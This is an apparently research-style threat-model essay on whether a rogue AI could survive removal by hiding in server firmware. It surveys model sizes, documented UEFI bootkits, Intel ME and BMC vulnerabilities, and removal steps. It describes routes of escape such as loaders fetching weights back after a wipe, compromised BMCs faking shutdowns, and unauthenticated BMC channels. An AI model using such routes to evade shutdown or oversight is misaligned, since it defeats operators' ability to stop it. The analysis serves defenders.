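Small models have the most trouble with long tasks. *AgenticQwen* (2026), which presents tool-using models of 8 and 30 billion parameters, reports strong results but says that open-ended work and very long contexts are still hard for models of this size. In-depth web searches, for example, can require more text than they accept. *Towards Persistent Case-Based Memory for Autonomous Data Science* (2026) notes that all language models get worse at using information as their context grows, and that the problem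 is worse for small ones. It adds that this contributed to a general view, formed before the latest open models, that small models could not handle long data-science projects by themselves. Evading removal for weeks would also be a long, open-ended task.

Models may also stop being reliable below a certain size. *How Small Can 6G Reason?* (2026) tested models from 135 million to 7 billion parameters on decisions about running a mobile network. They became much more stable at around 1 to 1.5 billion parameters and improved little beyond 3 billion. The study covers one narrow field, and better training could move the threshold. But even its smallest model had twice as many parameters as a 32 MB chip could hold. The smallest model in Liquid AI's LFM2.5 family has 230 million parameters and would take up 115 MB at 4 bits per parameter, and it isn't marketed as a substitute for a trillion-parameter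 agent.

The objection fails for UEFI and the management engine because a 3-billion-parameter model at 4 bits takes up about 1.5 GB, nearly 50 times the capacity of the 32 MB chip. It is more serious for BMCs. On a newer board with gigabytes of memory and storage, neither capacity nor bandwidth strictly rules out a model that small. The argument for BMCs therefore depends on the limited abilities of such a model, which is weaker assurance because the next release could be more capable.

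### Cheaper is not the same as smaller

AI can get cheaper to use without models shrinking at the same rate. Mistral trained Large 4 for another three weeks between the preview and the release of the weights, and the model still had a trillion parameters. Its score on Terminal-Bench 4.0, a test of work at a computer's command line, rose from 28% to 41%, while it wrote 30% fewer tokens, which made it cheaper to use. On another coding index, it roughly tied with a rival model, GLM-5.3, while using 47% fewer tokens per task.

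Mixture-of-experts designs widen the difference. The computation for each token depends mainly on the active parameters, but the owner has to store all the parameters because the next token may need a different set. Liquid AI's 24-billion-parameter model does as much arithmetic per token as a 2-billion-parameter model, but at 4 bits per parameter it takes up 12 GB instead of 1 GB. In Li's data, a mixture-of-experts model's total size was also a better predictor of its knowledge than its active size.

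Prices can also fall for other reasons, such as better chips or fuller use of existing ones. For finding a rogue AI's weights, the only figure that matters is the size of the smallest model that could do the harm in question.

### Where the weights have to be

A model on the scale of Large 4 can't fit in a server's firmware. Its weights have to be on ordinary storage, such as the server's drives, a storage system on the network or a backup. Defenders can search all of these places and erase what they find. A firmware implant could at most be a small program that fetches the weights from one of these places.

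From this, defenders know what kind of place to search but not how many such places there are. An AI company's storage is full of legitimate model files, so a file of several hundred gigabytes doesn't stand out there as it would on an office PC. The weights can also be used outside a data centre. Unsloth says its smallest version of Large 4 should run on a desktop Mac with 256 GB of memory, or on two of NVIDIA's small desktop AI computers. The size of these models partly supports the first answer, that somebody can always cut the power, because they are too large for the chips on the motherboard. The support is limited because a compressed copy of a very large model still fits on a single consumer drive.

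The conclusion for UEFI flash would no longer hold if a model with fewer than about 130 million parameters could carry out long agent tasks unaided, but nothing published in 2026 comes close. For BMCs with gigabytes of storage, the result to watch for is a model of a few billion parameters that can copy itself, obtain resources and resist a determined effort to remove it. METR judged in early 2026 that the far larger agents in use inside the leading AI companies could not yet resist such an effort. Hardware could also change the answer, but it is much further from doing so, since a 64 MB chip would have to double in capacity about twelve times to hold even the 233 GB version of Large 4.

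## What boot-level implants have done, and whether a small one could restore a large program

A large model doesn't fit in firmware, so the remaining worry is that a small program there could restore the model from somewhere else. Spies and criminals have hidden small programs in PC start-up code since at least 2011, and security companies have analyzed several of them. None involved AI, but the published analyses describe what each program survived, what it started and what it needed to work.

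Replacing the disk removes a bootkit stored on it but not an implant in the SPI flash, and news reports often blur the two. Schneier on Security's *BlackLotus Malware Hijacks Windows Secure Boot Process* (2023) lists BlackLotus among the bootkits that live on a disk partition, then relays a claim that UEFI bootkits survive replacement of the hard drive. That is true of implants in flash, but the Russian security company Kaspersky says that formatting the drive and reinstalling the operating system is typically enough to remove bootkits on the boot partition.

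### From CIH to BlackLotus

CIH, a virus also known as Chernobyl, was the first malware to become famous for attacking PC firmware, but it only destroyed the firmware. It appeared in 1998 and did its best-known damage the following year. It overwrote the BIOS so that the computer would no longer boot, according to a post in the forum thread *Mebromi, a bios-flashing trojan*. CIH left nothing in the chip that could run, so victims had to restore a working BIOS but did not have to deal with malware persisting there.

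In 2011 the Chinese security company Qihoo 360 found malware that used the BIOS to stay on a machine. Webroot's analysis, *Mebromi* (Giuliani, 2011), called it the first real malware to target the BIOS since a proof of concept in 2007. It infected computers in China, and only those with a BIOS made by Award. Each time the computer started, the BIOS code altered the master boot record, a part of the disk whose code runs before the operating system (The Register, *Malware burrows deep into computer BIOS to escape AV*, 2011). The malware then infected a Windows system program and used Windows to download more malware (Tom's Hardware, *Webroot Discovers BIOS Rootkit*). Cleaning the disk didn't help for long, because the BIOS code would overwrite the boot record again. Giuliani warned that a tool for cleaning the BIOS would have to be "totally error-proof", since a mistake could leave the computer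 unable to start (quoted in SC Magazine).

Giuliani also thought BIOS malware was unlikely to become a major threat. An infected boot record works on almost any PC, but BIOS code has to match each manufacturer's product and each version of it. The later cases mostly fit this prediction, since they are rare and several work only on particular boards.

Kaspersky announced another kind of firmware implant in February 2015. The Equation Group, a hacking team that many researchers link to US intelligence, had modules that could reprogram the firmware of hard drives from more than a dozen brands. The altered firmware survived formatting and reinstallation of the operating system, and it could keep a hidden area of the drive that also survived both. Kaspersky found very few infected drives and thought the group reserved the method for its most valuable targets. Scanning for the implant was nearly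 impossible because most drives let software write firmware but not read it back. An owner who suspected an implant could remove it by discarding the drive.

LoJax was the first implant that researchers publicly documented in the UEFI firmware of a real victim's computer. *LoJax* (2018), a white paper from the Slovak security company ESET, attributes the implant to Sednit, also known as Fancy Bear. The targets were mostly government bodies in the Balkans and in Central and Eastern Europe, and ESET confirmed at least one computer with the malicious module in its SPI flash. Each time that computer started, the module wrote two files to the Windows disk. One was a small remote-access program, and the other set it to run whenever Windows did. Reinstalling Windows or replacing the disk did not remove the malware, because the module wrote the files again at the next start. ESET recommended rewriting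 the flash chip with clean firmware or, failing that, replacing the motherboard.

Secure Boot would not have stopped LoJax because it does not verify the firmware in the flash chip, but Boot Guard would have prevented the altered machine from starting. ESET also concluded that the tool for writing to the chip would have failed on a properly configured modern system.

In 2020, Kaspersky found the second public case, in which altered UEFI firmware put malware on the victim's machine. The malware was part of a larger set of tools called MosaicRegressor, which attackers had used against diplomats and members of a non-governmental organisation.

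MoonBounce, which Kaspersky described in January 2022, also sat in the SPI flash, but it left no trace on the disk because everything it started ran only in memory. Kaspersky found it on a single machine, which supported neither Boot Guard nor a TPM, using a firmware scanner it had added to its products in 2019. The last program in the chain that Kaspersky could examine tried to download a further stage from a fixed web address. Kaspersky never obtained that stage, so only the attackers know the implant's final purpose. Several other machines on the network carried ordinary malware, some of which contacted the same server, so rewriting one flash chip would not have removed the intruders. Kaspersky identified them with medium to high confidence as APT41, a Chinese-speaking group, or a close affiliate.

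Kaspersky's *CosmicStrand*, published later in 2022, describes an implant in the firmware of Gigabyte and ASUS motherboards that shared an older chipset. Its known victims were private individuals in China, Vietnam, Iran and Russia. The infected firmware component was about 97 KB, including the manufacturer's own code. At each start, the implant loaded itself into Windows, waited ten minutes, tested the internet connection and requested its payload from a server. Like LoJax, it survived a disk replacement, and Kaspersky gave the same two remedies. An owner who replaced the motherboard then had to reinstall Windows.

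CosmicStrand also changed the known chronology of these implants. Kaspersky traced its use back to the end of 2016, and Qihoo 360 had described an early variant in 2017, a year before ESET announced LoJax. Implants become public in the order in which somebody notices them, which may be years after attackers began using them. Dark Reading's *Rare 'CosmicStrand' UEFI Rootkit Swings into Cybercrime Orbit* notes that other UEFI rootkits have come to light only infrequently.

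BlackLotus was again stored on the disk, taking up about 80 KB on the EFI system partition. ESET's *BlackLotus UEFI bootkit myth confirmed* (2023) presented it as the first publicly known bootkit that could get past Secure Boot. Its developer had been selling it on hacking forums for $5,000 since at least October 2022. After each start, it loaded a driver, which among other things protected the bootkit's files from deletion, and a downloader, which could fetch and run other programs.

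According to ESET, attackers might choose the disk, even though defenders can inspect it more easily, because a bootkit there has nearly the same powers as a firmware implant and can be installed without defeating the protections around the flash chip.

BlackLotus doesn't fit neatly into either group. During installation it added the attackers' key to a list in the motherboard's non-volatile memory, so that the machine would accept boot code signed with that key. Replacing the disk removes the bootkit but leaves the key. The key can't run or download anything by itself, but it weakens the machine's defences against the same attackers. ESET therefore recommends reinstalling Windows and deleting the key, which someone has to do in person.

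### Why fully patched machines accepted BlackX

The most recent case repeats the BlackLotus method more than three years after ESET explained it. Kaspersky's *New BlackX UEFI bootkit exploiting Baton Drop* (2026) describes a bootkit that attackers used in early 2026 against diplomatic institutions in Tajikistan, Uzbekistan and Turkmenistan. Kaspersky suspects APT41 again, according to The Hacker News' *BlackX UEFI Bootkit Bypasses Secure Boot on Patched Windows Systems Missing Revocations* (2026). Kaspersky believes the attackers studied BlackLotus, whose source code has never been public, and built a copy.

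Microsoft fixed Baton Drop, a flaw in some Windows boot files, in January 2022. The investigators first assumed that the victims had not installed the fix, but they found every necessary update in place, according to Antipov's (2026) article for a Russian security news site, *Хакеры воскресили опаснейший буткит BlackLotus. Новый BlackX научился обходить защиту Windows*.

The update had given those machines corrected boot files, but it had not made their firmware reject the old ones. The flawed files still carried genuine Microsoft signatures, so an attacker could install an old copy and the firmware would run it. To close this gap, administrators have to add the certificate behind those signatures to the machine's list of revoked certificates. Microsoft had left that step to them, and it requires changing Windows settings, updating the trusted certificates and running a special task. Few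 organisations seem to have realised they needed to do it.

Microsoft did not revoke the old files automatically because, as Antipov explains, doing so could stop some computers from working, such as those with several operating systems or outdated recovery tools. Writing about BlackLotus in 2023, ESET likewise warned that revocation could leave thousands of outdated systems, recovery images and backups unable to boot.

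The certificate expired on 19 October 2026, days before the reports on BlackX came out, but only revocation, not expiry, stops the firmware from accepting files signed with it. That July, ESET's *Forgotten UEFI shims undermining Secure Boot* (2026) had identified eleven more flawed boot loaders with Microsoft signatures.

Once installed, BlackX loaded a driver that tried to disable security programs and hide its own files. If someone tried to open one of those files, the driver opened Windows Calculator instead. Separate programs did the spying, including one that received commands through Google Drive, OneDrive and Yandex Disk. In the attack that Kaspersky detected, Kaspersky's security software blocked the attempt to disable it, and the attackers got no further.

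The attackers had administrator rights on each machine before they installed BlackX, which could not itself be used to break in. Microsoft had stressed the same limit for BlackLotus, describing it as a way to persist and avoid detection rather than to gain access. A rogue AI would likewise have to control a machine before it could leave anything in the start-up code, so detecting the intrusion at that earlier stage would give defenders a chance to prevent the implant from being installed.

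| Malware | Where it sat | After a new disk | What it started | What removes it |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mebromi (2011) | BIOS and boot record | BIOS part remains | A downloader | Clean BIOS, then clean disk |
| Equation Group (2015) | Drive firmware | Gone with the old drive | Kept a hidden storage area | New drive |
| LoJax (2018) | SPI flash | Remains | A remote-access program | Clean firmware or new motherboard |
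| MoonBounce (2022) | SPI flash | Remains | A downloader, in memory only | Clean firmware |
| CosmicStrand (2022) | SPI flash | Remains | A payload from a server | Clean firmware or new motherboard |
| BlackLotus (2023) | Boot partition | Only the attackers' key remains | A driver and a downloader | Windows reinstall and deletion of the key |
| BlackX (2026) | Boot partition | Presumably as for BlackLotus | A driver and spying programs | Presumably as for BlackLotus |

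### Small loaders and the programs they start

In nearly all these cases, the part that runs first is a small loader. It gets control early, passes it to Windows, and leaves the main work to ordinary programs, often downloaded over a network. The Equation Group's drive firmware is a partial exception because it also provided storage for data.

There are practical reasons for this division. UEFI code runs before Windows is in memory, and most of it has finished by the time Windows takes over. Kaspersky calls the handover the main task of CosmicStrand's firmware code, and almost everything that code did before contacting the server prepared for it. Firmware also lacks much of what an ordinary program relies on. It usually has no software for writing to a Windows disk, so LoJax had to carry its own, which its makers took from the leaked code of a company called Hacking Team. A small programming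 error at this level can also crash the whole machine, which is a good reason to keep the code short.

The sample is small and probably unrepresentative, because defenders often notice these implants by the programs they start. ESET, for example, began investigating BlackLotus when its own products detected the downloader. An implant that never started anything in Windows and never used the network would be much harder to find, so the pattern may partly reflect what researchers can see. But an implant that does nothing outside the firmware is also less useful to its owner, which is some reason to think the pattern is real.

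The closest precedent for restoring a large program from a small one is legitimate. LoJack is anti-theft software from the company Absolute Software, and many laptops came with part of it already in their firmware. A thief would probably wipe the disk, so the software had to be able to return. ESET describes how it worked around 2008, once the owner had switched it on:

1. When the laptop started, the firmware module looked for the Windows disk and changed a program there that Windows runs early on.
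2. That program installed a small agent and made it start with Windows.
3. The agent checked whether the full LoJack program was running. If it wasn't, the agent downloaded it from Absolute Software's server.
4. The full program then tracked the laptop and helped the owner recover it.

This is a complete example of a program returning after a wipe without being stored in the firmware. Sednit's hackers needed to change only a few tens of bytes in the small agent, mainly to make it contact their server instead of the company's. LoJax took its name from this altered agent. ESET never saw the agent download anything, although it could. ESET suspected that the hackers sometimes kept it as a way back into a network in case they lost their other access.

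LoJack could return reliably because a company stored the full program on a server and kept that server running. By contrast, one of CosmicStrand's two known server names pointed to a working address only from December 2016 to June 2017, and the other only from March to July 2020. Outside those periods, Kaspersky says, the implant "would have been inoperative". It could last as long as the motherboard, but the attackers may have used their victims' machines for only a few months.

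That evidence has gaps. The records Kaspersky used can miss a server that comes back briefly, and Kaspersky thought other versions with other servers probably existed. The inoperative implant also remained on infected computers, so if someone had brought the server back, an infected computer could have fetched the payload at its next start.

### What a loader would need to restore a model

Suppose a rogue AI left a loader in a server's firmware, and defenders then erased the disks. The loader could restore the model only if a usable copy of the weights remained somewhere it could reach. If that copy was in private storage, the loader would also need credentials that still worked.

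A model also needs more powerful hardware than spyware does. CosmicStrand's payload could run on any PC it infected, but a model like Mistral Large 4 needs accelerators with hundreds of gigabytes of memory, which most office PCs lack. The 4-bit version of the model's weights is more than seven million times the size of BlackLotus and would take about 80 minutes to download at one gigabit per second. That is quick enough to be practical, but it gives defenders more to notice than a spyware download does.

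The comparison with LoJack is therefore strongest for AI servers, which have suitable accelerators and a fast connection to storage full of model files. But there is the least evidence about those machines, since every implant in the table targeted Windows PCs and AI servers generally run Linux. Mundobytes' *UEFI Bootkit* describes a Linux bootkit, Bootkitty, which surfaced in November 2024. Bootkitty was a proof of concept from a Korean training programme, with no confirmed victims, and it wouldn't run with Secure Boot on unless someone had first installed its makers' certificate. Its existence makes it hard to argue that Linux is immune, but gives little indication of how often such an attack would succeed.

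Human attackers can also rent another server when the police or a hosting company shuts theirs down. If every running copy of an AI has stopped, no AI is left to do this, so restoration would depend on whatever was already in place, such as a backup the company had forgotten or a rented account somebody was still paying for. A human accomplice could also keep a copy available, but could then probably start the model without any help from firmware.

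If another copy of the AI is still running, the loader isn't needed to restore it, but that copy could use the loader to get back into the cleaned machine. ESET suspected that LoJax served this purpose in some cases. The documented implants are much better evidence for this danger than for the restoration of a model, because several of them could fetch and run whatever their operators chose.

### Which removal steps break the dependence

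Some common removal steps affect the loader, others affect its ability to fetch a model, and a few affect neither.

| Step | Loader in SPI flash | Restoration of the model |
|---|---|---|
| Reinstall the operating system | Remains | Still possible if a copy exists elsewhere |
| Replace the disk | Remains | Still possible, unless the only copy was on that disk |
| Revoke flawed boot files | Remains | Still possible |
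| Disconnect the machine from all networks | Remains | Impossible from a copy elsewhere until someone reconnects it |
| Shut down the server holding the copy | Remains | Suspended, unless the loader can reach another copy |
| Revoke the credentials it would use | Remains | Impossible from storage that requires them |
| Take out the accelerators | Remains | A large model can't usefully run on that machine |
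| Delete every copy of the weights | Remains | Impossible |
| Install clean firmware or replace the motherboard | Gone | The loader can't do it, but a copy elsewhere may still run |

Reinstalling the operating system, which most people would try first, leaves the dependence intact. It removes the programs that the loader started, but the loader can put them back on the clean system. Revocation is also limited, even against a bootkit on the disk. It prevents new infections that rely on the revoked files, but ESET found that an installed copy of BlackLotus would keep working because, after the first infection, it relied on the attackers' own key.

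Disconnecting the machine or shutting down the server works only until the connection is restored. CosmicStrand spent years cut off from its server but remained on the motherboard. For a company that has just stopped a rogue AI, a temporary measure may still be very useful, because it gives investigators time to look for copies of the weights and revoke credentials. The danger is that someone will reconnect the machine because it has been quiet, when a loader with no server to contact would be quiet too.

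BlackX shows why a company can't rely on blocking suspicious addresses. Its spying program exchanged commands and files through cloud storage services that many offices use every day, so blocking those services might disrupt the company's own work. The provider could close the attackers' account, but someone would first have to identify it.

Deleting every copy of the weights avoids these problems and works even if defenders never find the loader, but they cannot easily be sure they have found every copy. If they suspect the firmware of a drive that held the weights, formatting the drive is not enough. The Equation Group's implant could keep data in an area that formatting didn't reach. Replacing the drive and destroying the old one removes both the firmware and the data.

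Installing clean firmware removes the loader wherever the copies may be, provided that the new firmware replaces the old. ESET notes that even a routine firmware update may remove an implant like LoJax if the update rewrites the whole UEFI region of the chip. The operator should then reinstall the operating system, because programs that the loader started earlier may still be on the disk. If the operator reinstalls first and restarts the machine before replacing the firmware, the loader may infect the new system.

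If the model's weights are public, the loader would not need a secret server, and defenders could not shut down every source. They could still keep the machine off the network until they had removed the loader, revoke the agent's credentials, and delete its instructions and record of past work.

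## Controllers that run while the server is off

Rewriting the UEFI firmware doesn't clean the whole server, because the management engine and the BMC run their own code beneath the operating system. An operator trying to stop a rogue AI can use the BMC to switch a server off remotely, but an implant in the BMC would still be running afterwards.

### What each controller can reach

A login to the BMC gives nearly as much control as physical access to the server. *Lights Out* (Moore, 2026), a talk at the Black Hat security conference, lists what one login controls: the keyboard, screen and mouse, the disk or disk image that the server starts from, firmware updates and the power button. Administrators often send these commands through IPMI, a protocol more than twenty years old. Its specification allows a BMC "full access to system memory and I/O space", according to a description published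 in *The Eavesdropping System in Your Computer* (Schneier, 2013).

In practice, a controller's access to main memory depends on the model. In 2019, researchers used an HPE server's BMC to read the encryption keys from main memory after the NotPetya malware had locked the server. In August 2026, Moore was still working towards comparable access on servers with ASPEED controllers, and the main processor's memory protections sometimes interfered.

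Operators accept the risk because they would otherwise have to send someone to the rack. A server whose operating system has crashed can't accept ordinary remote commands, but its BMC can restart it, show its screen and reinstall its software. InfoQ's *BMC Vulnerabilities Put Thousands of Servers at Risk of Hardware-Level Compromise* calls BMCs essential to large clouds and GPU clusters.

The BMC can do all this with the server off because standby power feeds its processor, memory and flash. "Only removing AC power stops it," Moore writes. In *BTS #54* (2025), a podcast episode from the firmware-security company Eclypsium, the host says that if a server has a rocker switch on the back of its power supply, the BMC is typically still getting power unless somebody flips that switch.

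Vlad Babkin of Eclypsium explains that some BMCs also accept commands from the server's own operating system without a password, and that manufacturers intended this. An intruder or AI agent with administrator rights on the server may therefore not need to break into the separate management network. Only some BMCs let the owner turn this channel off, and doing so disables some of the BMC's functions.

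The management engine is less useful to a server's operator, but the machine can't start without it. *How to Hack a Turned-Off Computer* (2017), a paper from the security company Positive Technologies, also describes the engine as the root of trust for Boot Guard. The slides for the same research, *How To Hack A Turned Off Computer* (Goryachy, 2017), add that the engine can work while the main processor is powered down.

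Researchers disagree about how much the engine can access. According to the paper, it has virtually unlimited access to the data on a computer, including network packets and images on graphics cards. According to *Intel ME Myths and Reality*, a 2017 conference talk, the engine can read and write main memory, except for some protected areas, but needs help from the machine's firmware or drivers to access most other hardware.

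### Researchers' code in the management engine

The published cases of unauthorised code running inside the engine come from researchers, and *Introducing Ring -3 Rootkits* (Tereshkin and Wojtczuk, 2009) presented the first. On a computer with Intel's Q35 chipset, the researchers' code could read main memory, had its own link to the network card and stayed active while the computer slept. It didn't work on the newer Q45 chipset. Xen, a program for running several operating systems on one machine, could also use a protection built into Intel's hardware to keep the code out of Xen's own memory, although the researchers thought a determined attacker might get around this. The result fits the more cautious account of what the engine can reach. Intel responded by encrypting the region of memory the researchers had used and checking its contents.

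Eight years passed before anyone published a second way to run code there. Mark Ermolov and Maxim Goryachy of Positive Technologies reported it to Intel in June 2017, and Intel then did its own review of the engine's firmware. The resulting advisory, SA-00086, published on 20 November, listed eight flaws, the worst of which scored 8.2 out of 10 on the industry's standard severity scale (Intel, 2017). The affected processors included the first eight generations of Core and several Xeon server families. An attacker could use the flaws to run code "outside the visibility of the user and operating system". The attacker could also impersonate the engine, which would undermine attestation, the signed evidence of what a machine started with.

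According to Intel's support page on the advisory, seven of the eight flaws required physical access to the flash chip if the computer's manufacturer had turned on the write protection Intel recommends. Software can't attach a device to a chip, so on such a machine a rogue AI would probably have needed a human accomplice to exploit them. If the manufacturer had left the protection off, control of the operating system's kernel was enough. The eighth flaw could be exploited over a network, but only with a valid administrator password for the engine. Ermolov and Goryachy thought remote attacks through their own flaw were also possible if several other protections had failed first.

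Intel fixed the flaws, but each manufacturer had to release its own update because manufacturers customise the engine's firmware. The researchers warned that an updated engine would still accept older firmware, so an attacker who could write to the chip might bring the flaws back. BlackLotus exploited a similar gap, since machines with corrected Windows boot files still accepted the old ones.

Attackers have used Active Management Technology (AMT), the remote-management feature that runs on the engine in office PCs. A group that Microsoft calls PLATINUM transferred files over one of AMT's communication channels. Microsoft reported that the channel works independently of the operating system, so a firewall on the PC could not detect the traffic. According to the Microsoft post that Colon quotes in *Attackers Abuse Intel Chip Management Feature to Load Malware*, the group's malware was the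 first known to misuse the feature.

AMT also had a serious flaw of its own, listed in a public register of flaws as CVE-2017-5689, which gave unauthorised users full access to the PC. MITRE's *CVE-2017-5689* gives it a severity of 9.8 and marks exploitation as active. In January 2022, CISA (2022) added it to the US government's catalogue of flaws that attackers are known to exploit, and gave federal agencies until July to fix it.

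PLATINUM used a feature as a hidden channel for malware that ran in Windows, and the AMT flaw let people in through a management service, so neither case is evidence of an implant in the engine itself. Servers don't support that service, so both cases matter more for office PCs than for the machines that run large models. SA-00086 is more relevant to servers because it covers flaws in the server version of the engine's firmware, which also scored 8.2.

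### Attacks and implants in BMCs

Attackers have a longer history with BMCs. In 2013 the researcher Dan Farmer published several weaknesses in IPMI, and the US government issued an alert about them that July. By 2018, the JungleSec ransomware operation was using BMCs to get into servers.

In 2021, the security company Amnpardaz found an actual implant, which became known as iLOBleed, in iLO 4, the BMC on a generation of HPE servers. It had been there since about 2020. According to Moore's talk, it could wipe the server's disks on command. When an administrator tried to upgrade the BMC's firmware, the implant simulated the upgrade and stayed where it was. A BMC reports its own firmware version, so an administrator who relied on that report would have believed the upgrade had worked.

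According to Ars Technica's *Supermicro server motherboards can be infected with unremovable malware*, HP had released a fix four years earlier for the flaw that the attackers used, but the owners of the infected servers had not installed it. Prompt updates would have prevented these infections, but once the implant was in place, an update sent through the BMC was no longer a dependable way to remove it.

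In June 2025, CVE-2024-54085, which Babkin had discovered, became the first BMC flaw in CISA's catalogue. It let anyone who could reach the BMC's management interface become its administrator without a password. The flaw is in MegaRAC, a firmware package from American Megatrends (AMI) that many server makers adapt and ship under their own names. Goodin (2025) reported in *Actively exploited vulnerability gives extraordinary control over server fleets* that the flaw was rated 10 out of 10 for severity and put thousands of servers at risk.

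CISA adds a flaw to its list only after checking a report that somebody has exploited it, so there is good evidence that attackers used this one. But a week after the listing, Eclypsium did not know who the attackers were or what they had done after getting in. Its host suggested Chinese espionage groups, but said the names came from a language model.

Babkin offered two explanations for why the first listing came twelve years after Farmer's warnings. One was that BMCs were hard to attack, because large data centres usually keep them on a separate network and earlier flaws took more skill to exploit. The other was that "it's the first time we find out about it". The second explanation is hard to dismiss because most security software runs in the operating system and can't inspect a BMC. The catalogue therefore doesn't show how common these attacks are.

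AMI's fix has reached servers unevenly. Each server maker has to adapt it, and makers number their versions differently, so an owner can't easily tell from the version number whether a machine is safe. Some servers are too old to get the fix at all. For those, Eclypsium advises isolating the BMC or, in the worst case, buying a new server.

### The check on new firmware

A BMC should install new firmware only if its maker has signed it. If that check works, an intruder who briefly controls a BMC can't use the update process to leave altered firmware behind. Researchers at the security company Binarly bypassed the check on Supermicro boards, then bypassed the fix twice.

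Supermicro released its first fix in January 2025. By May, Binarly had found a way to bypass it, along with a separate flaw in the method that other Supermicro boards use to check firmware. Supermicro fixed both in September, and Binarly bypassed both fixes in October. Supermicro released a third set of fixes in January 2026. In *Broken Trust*, a talk about this work, Matrosov and Pagani (2026) say the issues took one year and three release cycles to resolve.

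An attacker who was already an administrator of the BMC could install altered firmware that would pass the check and give lasting control of both the BMC and the server's operating system, according to TechRadar's *Experts warn Supermicro motherboards can be infected with "unremovable" new malware* (2025). One of the flaws also bypassed the root of trust. "Unremovable" is probably too strong, since an owner can replace the board, but it is a fair warning about the normal update process, which would have to run on the controller the attacker had altered.

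These were demonstrations by researchers, not attacks. Supermicro kept the same signing keys in the last fix, so older firmware with the flaws may still have valid signatures. Other changes stop the boards from going back to that firmware for now, but Matrosov and Pagani warn that this may not last. On one of the two boards they discuss, an attacker with full control of the BMC could still bypass the new checks.

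This is more troubling on rented servers. Tom's Hardware's *Supermicro Servers Can Be Easily Backdoored After All* reported that in 2019 Eclypsium's researchers rented a physical server from IBM, put a backdoor in one of its microcontrollers and returned the server for other customers to use. An AI company that rents accelerators and whoever rents the same machines next both depend on how well the provider cleans such controllers between customers.

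### What researchers found in August 2026

Moore's 2026 work covered far more manufacturers and produced 123 confirmed flaws, which he grouped into 35 draft advisories for eight vendors. On 10 August, *Out of band, out of mind* (Kerner, 2026) described the flaws as largely unpatched. runZero, which Moore co-founded, lists OpenBMC, Supermicro, HPE, Dell, AMI, Raritan, H3C and Fujitsu among the affected products. It is withholding technical details until each vendor has had time to respond. On 15 September, *Lights Out*, a runZero post by todb (2026), disclosed the first critical flaws in OpenBMC, an open-source BMC system.

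Moore also scanned for BMCs that outsiders could reach. TechSpot's *Thousands of server motherboards are vulnerable to controller flaws* (2026) reported more than 86,000 on the public internet, 54% of which had at least one critical flaw. Nearly 29% of 126,761 BMCs on companies' internal networks had such a flaw.

One of the most common problems dates from Farmer's research in 2013. A BMC that uses IPMI will give a stranger a scrambled form of a password, which the stranger can then try to guess at leisure. TechSpot reports that as many as 75,000 exposed BMCs have this flaw, but Moore's slides list 24,129. *A 13-year-old flaw is exposing tens of thousands* (Plumb, 2026) reports that a separate study by the data-centre security company Lava found 24,650. The lower figure is more credible because two teams independently reached nearly the same number. The IPMI specification requires this behaviour,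 so the only full remedy is to stop using IPMI.

In the DEF CON version of the talk, Moore's *Lights Out* estimates that the new flaws raised the share of internal BMCs that are trivial to break into from 12% to 30%. That figure includes machines with default or weak passwords, and it doesn't show that attackers have used the new flaws. Lava says attackers are getting into data centres through BMCs, but the break-ins it describes in detail were carried out by its own testers, who guessed simple passwords.

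AI models did much of the searching. Moore's project used 38 billion tokens in about a month, half of them on measuring how widespread the problems were and only 6% on developing exploits. The models still needed a lot of supervision, since most of their leads were false and Moore's team tested the rest in emulators and on real servers. But BMC firmware used to be somewhat protected because it was tedious to study, and that protection is weakening. Attackers can buy the same help, and a capable AI agent could do some of this work itself.

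The danger to a well-run AI company is probably lower than the average across all servers, because such a company has more reason than most to isolate its BMCs. But Kerner reports that some of the exposed machines held a million dollars' worth of GPUs behind a web login with no password.

### NVIDIA's review of AI server firmware

NVIDIA's security researchers examined AMI's BMC firmware, which many data-centre servers use, without access to the source code. They found 18 flaws and wrote working exploits for nine. NVIDIA gives its DGX H100 as an example of a system that relies on a BMC. Moore dates the research to 2023.

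Some of the flaws gave access before any login, and the firmware lacked the protections against memory errors that are standard in modern software. The researchers got from the BMC into the server's operating system without its password. They could also read and write the SPI flash that holds UEFI, and used this access to turn off Secure Boot. The company says it tested and confirmed this attack path.

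The access to SPI flash matters for removal because, if the owner of a server like this rewrites UEFI but leaves a compromised BMC in place, the intruder could use the BMC to alter the new firmware. The owner has to deal with the BMC first or with both together.

AMI patched the flaws and coordinated fixes with its customers, while NVIDIA published its own notices to speed up the process. Babkin suspects that some server makers never installed all the patches, because a few of the flaws looked less dangerous than they were. NVIDIA recommends that owners keep BMCs on an isolated network and off the internet, install updates promptly, and watch for unexpected changes to firmware, settings and logins. It also tells them to ask vendors how they build and test BMC firmware, and to demand the missing memory protections. Moore also recommends a unique username and password for every BMC, and a dedicated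 network port.

The public cases differ most in whether anyone outside a laboratory has used them.

| Case | Affected | Severity | Evidence of use | Fix |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Code in the management engine (2009) | Intel Q35 chipset | No score | Demonstration | Protected memory |
| CVE-2017-5689, AMT | Intel business PCs | 9.8 | Attackers used it | Firmware update |
| SA-00086 (2017) | Core, Xeon and other Intel processors | Up to 8.2 | Demonstration | Update from each manufacturer |
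| iLOBleed (2021) | HPE iLO 4 | Implant that could wipe disks | Found on victims' servers | Earlier HP update blocked the way in |
| NVIDIA's review (2023) | AMI BMC firmware | Some flaws needed no login | Demonstration | Updates from AMI and server makers |
| CVE-2024-54085 | AMI MegaRAC | 10 | Attackers used it | Update, but not for some old servers |
| Supermicro firmware checks (2025) | Several Supermicro boards | Lasting control of the BMC | Demonstration | Third set of fixes, January 2026 |
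| Moore's research (2026) | Eight vendors | Some critical | Demonstration | Updates as vendors release them, isolation meanwhile |

iLOBleed is the only persistent implant in the table that investigators found on victims' machines. That is a small basis for estimating how often it happens, but it settles whether it can happen.

### Switching off through the BMC

When an operator turns a server off remotely, the command goes to the baseboard management controller (BMC), which checks that the operator is authorized, cuts power to the main processors and reports that the server is off. If the BMC's firmware is sound, this is by far the fastest way to stop a misbehaving model on hundreds of machines. An operator who has just discovered a rogue agent should probably do this immediately.

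If an intruder controls the BMC, the operator can't rely on it to shut the server down or to confirm that the server is off. The firmware could ignore the command, report a false result, or turn the server back on later. None of the published cases involved a faked shutdown, so this is an inference from what the controller does and from iLOBleed's faked upgrades. Someone standing at the rack would have other evidence, such as whether the fans were still running, and a server full of busy accelerators is loud and hot enough that it would be hard to mistake for one that is off.

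An intruder who controlled many BMCs could also turn off machines that the defenders need. Wes Dobry of Eclypsium describes someone who gets into an administrator's workstation, uses CVE-2024-54085 on every BMC within reach and shuts down an entire data centre. A company that plans to manage an emergency from its own servers should also plan for losing them.

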